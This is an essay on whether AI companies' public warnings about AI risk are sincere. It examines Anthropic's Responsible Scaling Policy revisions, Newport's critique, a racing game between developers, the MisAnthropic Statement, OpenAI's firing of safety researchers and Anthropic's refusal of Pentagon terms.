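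Amodei's essays don't lead readers to think that Anthropic doesn't build AI, so by this reasoning the public should judge Anthropic no more harshly than a company that builds the same models without warning anyone. But a warning can create other impressions, such as that the company is more careful than its rivals or would give up money for safety. If those impressions are false, the deception is as real as in the experiments. The fairer test of hypocrisy is therefore whether Anthropic builds AI as carefully as its warnings suggest.

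A later study by Emily Huppert and colleagues (2023) gives reason to doubt that people reliably forgive honest hypocrites. The researchers examined what happens to people who admit that lying is sometimes acceptable. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they conclude that hypocrisy hurts people socially but that admitting to moral nuance "is even worse". Anthropic's position is closer to nuance than to confession, because the company does not apologise for building a dangerous technology but argues that building it is right in the circumstances. Listeners may forgive that less readily than a simple admission of weakness.

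In three experiments published in 2009, Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz told consumers that a firm's conduct contradicted its statements about social responsibility. Consumers saw more hypocrisy when the statement came before the conduct than when it came after, and those who saw hypocrisy thought less of the firm. A firm could limit the damage by preparing consumers for criticism beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced their concern for safety before they sold powerful models, which is the order that made consumers in the experiments see more hypocrisy.

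### The climate scientist's electricity bill

Climate researchers are a closer parallel, because they warn of a danger that their own conduct contributes to. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber first studied them in surveys of about 3,000 Americans, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), they repeated part of the work with 3,646 people and added questions about policy.

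Participants in the later study imagined a talk by a leading climate researcher who advised them to fly less and save energy at home, and who also recommended a policy such as a carbon tax. An audience member then asked about the researcher's own home. Half the participants read that he had a modest house and efficient appliances, and half that he had a large house and a high energy bill. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the researcher with the modest house scored 0.51 and the one with the large house scored 0.07. The corresponding scores in the earlier study were 0.55 and 0.00.

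Part of that fall was to be expected, because one of the measure's six items covered whether the man's behaviour matched his advice. But that item could account for at most 0.33 of the 0.44 points, so the bill also lowered his ratings on other items.

It reduced support for the policies he recommended much less than it reduced his credibility. Support for most of them fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the drop for renewable energy was small enough to be due to chance. Even with the high bill, average support for every policy was neutral or better.

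Attari and colleagues also report a larger difference. Their model estimated that 32% of participants who found the researcher least credible intended to save energy at home, compared with 92% of those who found him most credible. This is weaker evidence about hypocrisy, because participants chose how credible to rate him. Someone already keen on saving energy would probably rate him higher whatever his energy bill.

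In a second experiment, with 1,772 people, the researcher used to fly a lot or waste energy but had since changed. Even a partial change restored his credibility to about that of a researcher with a low carbon footprint. People judged him by his current behaviour, which is encouraging for companies whose past conduct conflicts with their calls for caution.

*Advocacy*, a study of 47 climate scientists' concerns, cites evidence that scientists can campaign for widely accepted measures, such as cutting carbon dioxide, without losing public credibility. Attacks on their motives are more damaging. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, people changed their attitude to a scientific claim when told that the scientist had a conflict of interest, but not when told that the scientist was sloppy or poorly educated.

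These results apply only partly to AI companies. One researcher's house adds almost nothing to global emissions, whereas a leading AI developer may create a substantial share of the danger it describes, so its inconsistency looks worse. But Anthropic claims that its work makes AI safer for everyone, while the researcher did not claim that his large house was good for the climate. If Anthropic's claim is true, its conduct is consistent with its warnings. If it is false, the company has a more serious problem than hypocrisy. Attari's participants were also more liberal than the country as a whole, and they were judging an individual rather than a company. A direct test would compare how people respond to the same warning about AI from a company that builds it and from one that doesn't.

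*The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that people mostly point out inconsistency in others when they want to reject a message that threatens them. Someone frightened by talk of extinction would have a reason to look for faults in Amodei, but those faults may still be real.

### Newport's dilemma

The best-known version of the charge against AI companies comes from the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, who published it in the *New York Times* in June 2026. In a companion piece, *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford releasing a glossy report which warns that its F-150 pickup trucks might burst into flames and adds that Ford can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He finds Anthropic's "When AI Builds Itself" equally absurd and calls this style of publicity "doom trolling".

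Newport argues that the companies are in the wrong whatever they believe. If they really think their products might cause widespread harm, they should stop immediately and use all their resources to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are making millions of people anxious to enrich a few shareholders. He wants them to behave like normal consumer companies, which explain the benefits of their products, justify the costs and say they have no intention of causing a catastrophe.

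The argument overlooks the fact that belief comes in degrees. A developer who sees a 10% chance of disaster and a good chance of curing major diseases may be reckless to continue, but he is not lying when he mentions the risk. The argument is attractive because it requires no evidence about what Amodei believes.

Newport also assumes that stopping makes people safer. It would in Ford's case, because only Ford's trucks catch fire. If any manufacturer's truck could burn down the whole country, Ford stopping would help only if it led to fewer or safer trucks.

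Newport's advice that companies that don't stop building should stop warning is riskier than it looks. One reader of his essay compared these companies with fossil fuel companies, which knew in the 1970s that their business endangered the climate and hid it. An AI company that privately feared its product but talked only about benefits would be doing much the same. Newport can recommend this because he thinks the danger isn't real. In September he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". The dilemma doesn't help establish whether he is right. Ending the warnings would spare people needless anxiety if he is, but would deprive them of information they need if he isn't.

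Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years training models there and at OpenAI, wrote that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. In his view, many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon thinks they are sincere but still calls their race "a hubristic gamble".

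### If one company stopped alone

The companies reply that a developer who stopped alone would hand the lead to less careful ones. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries fixed odds of disaster whoever builds it, so he thinks it matters who does, and he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei's January essay made the same assumption, "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless", and so ruled out most of what might be done.

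A simple game shows when this reply works. Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or race. The market is worth 20. A developer that races alone takes all of it, and otherwise each gets 10. A catastrophe would cost each developer 100. Its probability is 5% if both slow down, 12% if only one races and 20% if both race. These numbers are invented to illustrate the structure of the game. Each developer's expected result is its share of the market minus the expected cost of a catastrophe.

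| A firm's expected result | Rival slows down | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It slows down | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 − 12 = −12 |
| It races | 20 − 12 = 8 | 10 − 20 = −10 |

Both firms prefer slowing down together, which gives them 5 each, to racing together, which gives them −10 each. But each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does. A firm that races gets 8 instead of 5 if its rival slows down, and −10 instead of −12 if its rival races. Both therefore race, although each could honestly say that it wanted a joint slowdown. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it means that racing does not prove a firm's warning insincere.

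This moral defence is weaker than it seems. If its rival is racing, a firm that cares only about preventing a catastrophe, and not about the market, should slow down, because that reduces the danger from 20% to 12%. Firms in this game race because they want the prize.

A company that says it builds AI for the good of the world must therefore also assume that the world would be in more danger without it. If the chance of catastrophe were 25% with a careless rival racing alone and 20% with a careful company racing alongside it, even an unselfish company would keep going. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is an argument for this assumption. He says it means getting good practices to spread through the industry, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

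People disagree about whether they have spread enough. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), an anonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, criticises the company at length but grants that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Zarkesh (2026), a former employee who led a research infrastructure team there, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic has nevertheless significantly accelerated the race, partly by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. These judgements are hard to check because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic.

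The result also depends on the 12% danger assumed when only one firm races. If that figure were above 15%, neither firm would want to race against a rival that had slowed down. Each would slow down if it could be sure that the other would too, so they would need a way to check on each other but no penalties. If it were below 10%, a firm would do better to slow down even while its rival raced. The claim that a firm must race whatever its rival does is true only if the figure is between 10% and 15%, and no one knows the real figure.

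The game also assumes that the firms choose once and cannot see what the other is doing. Real developers choose repeatedly and can disclose their choices. Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text, without any assurance that competitors would do the same. If rivals could follow one another's progress, each could slow down a little and keep slowing only if the others did too. Zarkesh admits that perplexity loss is a very rough guide to danger, and that OpenAI may favour it because it suits the company.

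### A duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has an objection that applies even if the companies are right about the race. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because one could do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". In terms of the game, a company that says the payoffs force it to race has to try to change them.

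Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders fail this test partly because they play down the danger. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon, saying that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. Amodei came closest to an answer when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A company will struggle to persuade governments to take drastic measures against a danger that its chief executive describes so mildly.

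Amodei has done some of what Soares asks by calling for a slower pace and proposing legislation. Hardly any company could meet the standard of "everything in your power." A more reasonable standard would be effort in proportion to the danger a company describes, and by that standard the lenient bill Anthropic drafted in the autumn counts against the company.

Some critics want Anthropic to go further and pause by itself. One suggestion is that it stop improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this and ask its competitors to join. Supporters point out that when Anthropic withheld Mythos, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, Claudia Plattner, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. They expect a pause would put even more pressure on competitors and governments.

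Sceptics answer that Mythos posed a specific danger that outsiders could check. A pause prompted by a general fear of losing control might look like more hype, and Anthropic could probably use the tactic only once. The company might also lose customers and staff, and with them the influence it would need to arrange a joint pause later. Both sides are guessing how competitors would respond.

CA23 infers that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. But CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, which would undermine the plan by leaving little time for the research. With such a short lead, Anthropic could also lose first place by pausing for three months, while slowing the rest of the field very little. The company says the same about stopping alone.

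Another weakness of the racing argument is that the racer decides how trustworthy its rivals are. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders and staff are sincere, but worries that they have an incentive to think badly of their competitors, especially OpenAI. The better they think of their competitors, the harder it is to justify their own speed on safety grounds. Zarkesh says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Its leaders may have had good reasons each time, but a belief that keeps supporting the more profitable choice deserves suspicion, even when the people who hold it are honest.

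### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic was racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite its warnings that people could lose control of such systems and that power could end up in too few hands. They accused the company of using safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public while it weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and called on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

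*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), an announcement by the Center for AI Safety, described a disconnect between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), one of the organisation's specific complaints was that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. This is the part of the case closest to Jordan's theory. If a company describes the same technology as a threat to one audience and an asset to another, at least one of them may get a false impression.

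About 90 signatories were listed on the first day. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports around 430 by the following evening, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 by 24 November. They included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematicians Peter Scholze and James Maynard. Soares and Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, also signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that promotes open models.

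People with such different views could sign because the text takes no position on whether Anthropic's warning is true. It attributes the warning to Anthropic and then criticises the company for acting against it. Readers who believe the warning can conclude that Anthropic is endangering everyone, while those who think the danger is exaggerated can conclude that the company is using fear to gain money and power. Under Newport's dilemma, the company is likewise at fault on either assumption.

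The text doesn't call for a pause, a law or open models, so the signatories also didn't have to agree on a remedy. The word "reckless" fits the first reading better, but a sceptic can take it to mean recklessness with power. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger of a company convinced that its own dominance serves the greater good (quoted in Constantin).

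Their agreement is therefore good evidence that many prominent people distrust Anthropic, but it has almost no bearing on how dangerous AI is. It also doesn't show what the public thinks, since the early signatories were mostly academics, activists and technology executives. Some have commercial interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

OpenAI, Google and xAI are in the same race, and the statement's introduction mentions Anthropic's rivals. But the signatories singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That is understandable if people punish false signals, but it gives companies an unfortunate incentive to say less about the dangers of AI, since a developer that builds equally dangerous AI and says less about the danger can expect less criticism of this kind.

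Investors did not seem to mind, and Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest ever, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report. Anthropic apparently did not answer the statement directly, but Amodei's essay of 30 November addressed some of the same issues. He conceded that the company had made many mistakes but maintained that its record validated the strategy. He said it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

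Other critics of Anthropic have given more mixed verdicts. Mowshowitz had written in October that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". Zarkesh gave Anthropic a great deal of credit for recent sacrifices but doubted that its overall effect had been good. The statement does not allow for such mixed verdicts. "Not a safe AI company" could mean that Anthropic is worse than its competitors, or that nobody can yet build this technology safely, and the second claim does not imply the first.

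### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI faced a similar charge in October, over conduct that outsiders could not see. Altman had endorsed a slower pace the month before and promised to admit outside evaluators. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

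OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

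Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. A careful AI company needs such rules, if only to stop others from stealing its models. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people who did not work on safety.

Even so, the timing made OpenAI look bad. It promised to open itself to evaluators, then weeks later fired staff in a dispute over contact with one. Wagner and his colleagues found that a company's statement does more damage when it comes before the apparently conflicting conduct than when it comes after. The appearance of hypocrisy is misleading if OpenAI's account is accurate. But if the researchers' account is accurate, the firings also make employees who fear for their jobs less likely to speak,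 and current and former employees such as Coxon provide some of the best evidence about whether AI companies believe their own warnings.

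## Statements without commitments, weakened pledges and costly acts

Some critics accuse AI companies of doing nothing about their own warnings and call the warnings performative, meaning made for show. The philosopher J. L. Austin, who introduced the word in the 1950s, used it in nearly the opposite sense, for utterances such as "I promise" that are acts in themselves and put the speaker under an obligation.

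In its popular sense, "performative" is a claim about motive, which outsiders can rarely check. But they can check whether a statement obliges a company to do anything, whether the company has changed its behaviour, and whether it would lose anything by going back on its word. The label is fair when the answer to all three is no, but it does not fit every statement that involves little sacrifice, because sincere people make those too.

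### When talk and actions are informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is sincere. In a 1996 article, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin explained that cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. Two friends who hope to meet have no reason to lie about which café they are walking to. Talk stops being informative when every kind of speaker would say the same thing. In the game above with two AI developers, a firm that plans to race does better if its rival slows down, so it would promise to slow down just as readily as a firm that meant it.

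Actions can be more informative than statements. Michael Spence showed how in a 1973 paper about job applicants, whose ability employers cannot see. If able people find a degree easier to get, they may be the only ones who think it worth the trouble. A degree is then evidence of ability even if the course taught them nothing. This costly signal would not work if a degree were equally hard for everyone to get.

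Suppose that a reputation for taking safety seriously is worth 10 to any AI company. If a speech is enough to earn it, sincere and insincere companies will both give one. Now suppose that only an act such as giving up a contract persuades the public, and that this costs a sincere company 4 and an insincere one 15. The sincere company would gain 6 by acting and the insincere one would lose 5, so only the sincere company would act. If the act cost the insincere company 8, it would act too. If the act cost the sincere company 12 and the insincere one 15, neither would act, so a company that doesn't make a sacrifice is not necessarily insincere.

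A sincere company and an insincere one lose the same money when they give up the same contract. The sincere company has more reason to give it up because it also gets something it wants, such as keeping its technology out of a use it considers dangerous. The acts that reveal most about a company's sincerity are therefore those that profit alone would not justify.

### Asking for the option to pause

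ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* criticised the wording of Anthropic's June paper in detail. ControlAI complained that newspapers had reported a call for a pause when Anthropic had written only that it would be "good for the world to have the option" of one. It did not object to the paper's warning, since it campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. A few days later, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, make a coordinated slowdown possible, a proposal ControlAI considered equally vague.

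ControlAI describes a deliberate technique in which a company expresses some concern to appeal to people who fear AI and some enthusiasm to appeal to people who want it faster, without committing to either position. Its best example is a CNN interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark whether the company wanted the industry to slow down or pause. Clark began by saying that Anthropic had built amazingly powerful technology and that "We're going to keep building it." ControlAI leaves out the rest of his answer, in which he talked about being able to ease off the accelerator. OpenAI's record on state AI laws fits the charge better. The company spent 2025 trying to get federal law to override them, then endorsed Illinois bills in spring 2026, one of which would largely have shielded it from liability.

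In 1989 Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that speaking to two audiences at once can keep a speaker honest, because a claim that pleases one may hurt the speaker's standing with the other. An AI company would take that risk if it told investors and safety campaigners, in the same sentence, that it would stop training under stated conditions. Vague wording avoids the risk, which supports ControlAI's criticism of the text, although a company might also be vague because its staff disagree or it has not decided.

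Anthropic's defenders reply that only a conditional offer to pause can work when rivals have to pause too. They argue that promising to pause whatever rivals do would let competitors overtake the company, while promising to continue regardless would rule out an agreement. People who expect disaster on the present course see a request for the option to pause as hedging. But someone who expects AI to turn out well if developers take precautions could sincerely want that option without wanting a pause now. In that case, the two sides disagree about how dangerous AI is, and neither needs to be misleading anyone.

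The reply justifies making the offer conditional, but not leaving the conditions unspecified. A promise can be both conditional and binding. US states that join the National Popular Vote compact agree to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once states with a majority of electors have joined. Each state knows exactly what will trigger its duty. Anthropic's June offer to join a verified pause did not specify which companies had to take part, what proof would be enough or how long the pause would last. A cynical company could make the same offer if it doubted that the conditions would ever be met.

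ControlAI's claim that the companies made "no concrete commitments" is nevertheless a little too strong. The June paper promised conversations about coordination and a published account of them, which is a small commitment. Four months earlier, in the latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had also set out firmer conditions for delaying its models. Those conditions attracted much less attention than the older, stronger promise they replaced.

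### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels, each requiring stricter safeguards than the one below. The levels were loosely based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) promised to stop making its models more capable, or to hold back new ones, if it became able to build models before it could follow the safety procedures for their level.

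The policy set out practical steps for keeping this promise. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months. It would stop training if a test suggested that the model was close to the next level and the safeguards for storing it securely were not ready. The company would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, Anthropic added that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. It foresaw loosening the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

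Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its Responsible Scaling Policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's interest in such policies. But the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental".

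Signing the policy required little of Anthropic in 2023, when no model was near the higher levels. A cynical company could have signed it and planned to revise it later, so signing was weak evidence of sincerity. But the first RSP did change what Anthropic did, and by that test it was not performative. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that without something very like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work required many departments to cooperate, and a public target made it harder for any of them to put it off. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

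Anthropic loosened the promise in stages. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), from October 2024, still contained a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, after missing a deadline by three days.

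On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor, but it applied the third level to a model for the first time that month. Critics were by then writing posts with titles such as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

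### The revision of February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The table compares it with the original.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause; Anthropic publishes its view of the risk and its reasons for going ahead |
| If competitors are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Stronger safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
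| When Anthropic promises to delay | Whenever a model outgrows the safeguards for its level | If Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all competitors at the same level have strong safeguards and it has not yet matched them |
| Plans for later safeguards | Define the next level before training models at the current one | A published "roadmap" of goals that are not hard commitments |
| Review by outsiders | None required for the company's own assessments of risk | A yearly check on procedure, and a review of some risk reports |

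The two conditions for delay in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are more definite than the June paper. They apply to models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. But Anthropic judges whether either condition holds, and the first lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its lead is less than a month, as one critic estimates, that condition may never apply. The second requires every competitor with such a model to be careful, so one reckless competitor would release Anthropic from it.

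Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, compared the texts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They point out that the exception added in 2024 had already made the old commitments conditional in principle. In their view, the main change is that Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead. Previously, it started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use.

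They also found a change that bears directly on the June warning. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write a formal case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model had not reached that threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with the higher one, about two years of progress in one year, and dropped the promise to write the case. By the time it warned in June that AI was starting to automate AI research, Anthropic had therefore given up a duty that was about to apply, though it was not hiding the problem, since it had begun publishing regular reports on its models' risks.

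### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

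Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that he did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in CNN, 2026). Anthropic already faced competition in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' models were no excuse. Competition had since become more intense, but the company had also changed its mind about what competition justifies.

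Karnofsky thinks the promise was distorting Anthropic's assessment of risk, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements. Anthropic knew that declaring a model to be over the line could force it to stop, at great cost and with little public benefit. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous abilities or that its safeguards would be good enough. A company may be more honest about danger if it can admit to it without having to shut down.

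This is a real problem with promises that a company enforces against itself, but dropping the promise may not have been the only remedy. An outside body could have decided whether a model had crossed the line. Karnofsky would answer that a pause by one company is usually a bad idea whoever orders it, because others would carry on and the public would probably think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, which were meant to speed up work on safeguards and prepare the way for regulation.

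He wrote that the change might lead regulators to decide that companies' statements about safety were "just cheap talk", since the companies did not plan to follow their own recommendations unilaterally, or to conclude that they must not leave safety to the companies. He thought both conclusions were mostly true.

### Why withdrawing a promise is expensive

Some critics of the rewrite agreed with its substance. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking a promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Another commenter wrote that people had chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky replied that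 he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

In one public exchange, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic objected that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. His words can be read that way, but that reading would have done little to reassure someone asking whether the company would stop.

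Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He objects to treating every revision as dishonourable, because that would make companies afraid to admit mistakes. Williams and Freund partly agree. They disliked the rewrite at first, but came to think that openly dropping a promise was better than leaving in place one the company would not honour. Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break its word in practice. He still thinks it should face consequences, since people had relied on the promise.

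Withdrawing a promise can leave Anthropic less trusted than if it had promised nothing. Suppose a listener thinks that 600 of 1,000 companies are reliable. Reliable companies keep a demanding promise 90% of the time and unreliable ones 20% of the time. If all 1,000 make such a promise, 60 reliable companies and 320 unreliable ones will withdraw it. She should then give a company that withdraws its promise about a 16% chance of being reliable. Her estimate for a company that never promised anything is still 60%.

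Anthropic's defenders can argue that a reliable company would often withdraw a promise like this one because it had turned out to do no good. If reliable companies did so half the time, 300 of them would withdraw along with the 320 unreliable ones, and her estimate would fall only from 60% to 48%. Most of the argument between Karnofsky and his critics is about how often a reliable company would withdraw such a promise. Each further withdrawal makes a figure as high as half harder to defend. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and later offered the RSP as the reason to trust the company.

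Trust also depends on whether people feel deceived. In an experiment that Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow published in 2006, participants played a game in which a partner at first kept money instead of sharing it. Trust recovered if the partner then behaved well for several rounds, but it never fully recovered if the partner had also made false promises. The money at stake was small and the players were strangers, but the result suggests that a company does itself more harm by overstating a commitment than by being openly selfish.

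A company could respond by promising less, which would make it look more consistent without making it any safer. But if nobody minded when companies withdrew their pledges, there would be little reason to believe a pledge in the first place. By Karnofsky's own account, staff met the RSP's targets partly to avoid the embarrassment of having to explain a failure.

### Refusing the Pentagon

In the week of the rewrite, Anthropic was under pressure to drop a different limit, its ban on the US military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a deadline for the company to lift these restrictions. CNN reported that if it refused, he planned to label it a supply chain risk and invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry.

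Anthropic is unlikely to have weakened the RSP to satisfy the Pentagon, although some coverage, including the headline of NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*, treated the two events as a single retreat. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and the RSP did not contain the limits that Hegseth objected to. Amodei refused to remove those limits. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon applied the label, which is normally meant for foreign suppliers that might sabotage American systems.

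Anthropic lost a defence contract worth up to $200 million, or about 2% of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The label was potentially much more expensive, because it might force military contractors to stop using Claude. Anthropic told a court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A federal judge in California put the measures on hold in late March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

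Anthropic also gained, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, and some ChatGPT users called for a boycott. Nobody has worked out how much of Anthropic's rapid growth that spring came from customers who admired the refusal, but the blacklisting clearly did not cripple the business.

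In the earlier example, an insincere company would lose 5 by making the sacrifice. If the sacrifice also attracts customers worth 6, the company gains 1 overall, so it makes the sacrifice too, and the act no longer distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones. The same happens whenever an insincere company expects the sacrifice to bring in extra business worth more than 5.

Amodei had to decide before he knew how customers would react. He knew about the contract, the threatened label and the threat of the Defense Production Act, but could at best guess at the surge in downloads. Later success therefore weakens the signal less than it seems to. He may still have had other commercial reasons to refuse. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its stated principles, and if the company could not replace them, it might have refused for their sake even if its leaders did not care about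 surveillance. OpenAI also said that its own deal contained similar limits. If it did, Anthropic may have been penalised for how it negotiated as well as for its principles.

Even with these doubts, the refusal is much better evidence than an essay, because it shows that Anthropic will accept a serious risk to keep some of its limits. But those limits concern what people do with AI, while the caution messages mostly concern AI that escapes control. The refusal also doesn't show that Anthropic would slow its research, which would risk its whole market position rather than one customer. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for the confrontation, and he has more hope for a stand that a company takes now than for a promise to take one later.

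### Checks that do not depend on the company's word

Listeners who cannot tell which promises a company will keep can ask for evidence that the company does not control. The British government's tests of Claude Mythos, for example, confirmed that the model was unusually good at hacking. Outside tests work best for factual claims like this. They are less useful for judging whether a company will behave well in the future, which is what a pledge is about.

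Under its 2026 RSP, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must submit the report to outside experts only if the report covers a model above the new threshold and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers see a nearly complete version, have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms. In February, none of Anthropic's models met the conditions, although the company was already running trials of the process. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and Williams and Freund conclude that it will, for now, effectively be "grading its own homework".

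Anthropic has since tightened this a little. From 29 April, according to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. The embedded evaluators whom Amodei promised in September can go further, because people working inside a company can compare its reports with what its staff do. But these arrangements are voluntary, and the company could end them as it ended the promise to pause.

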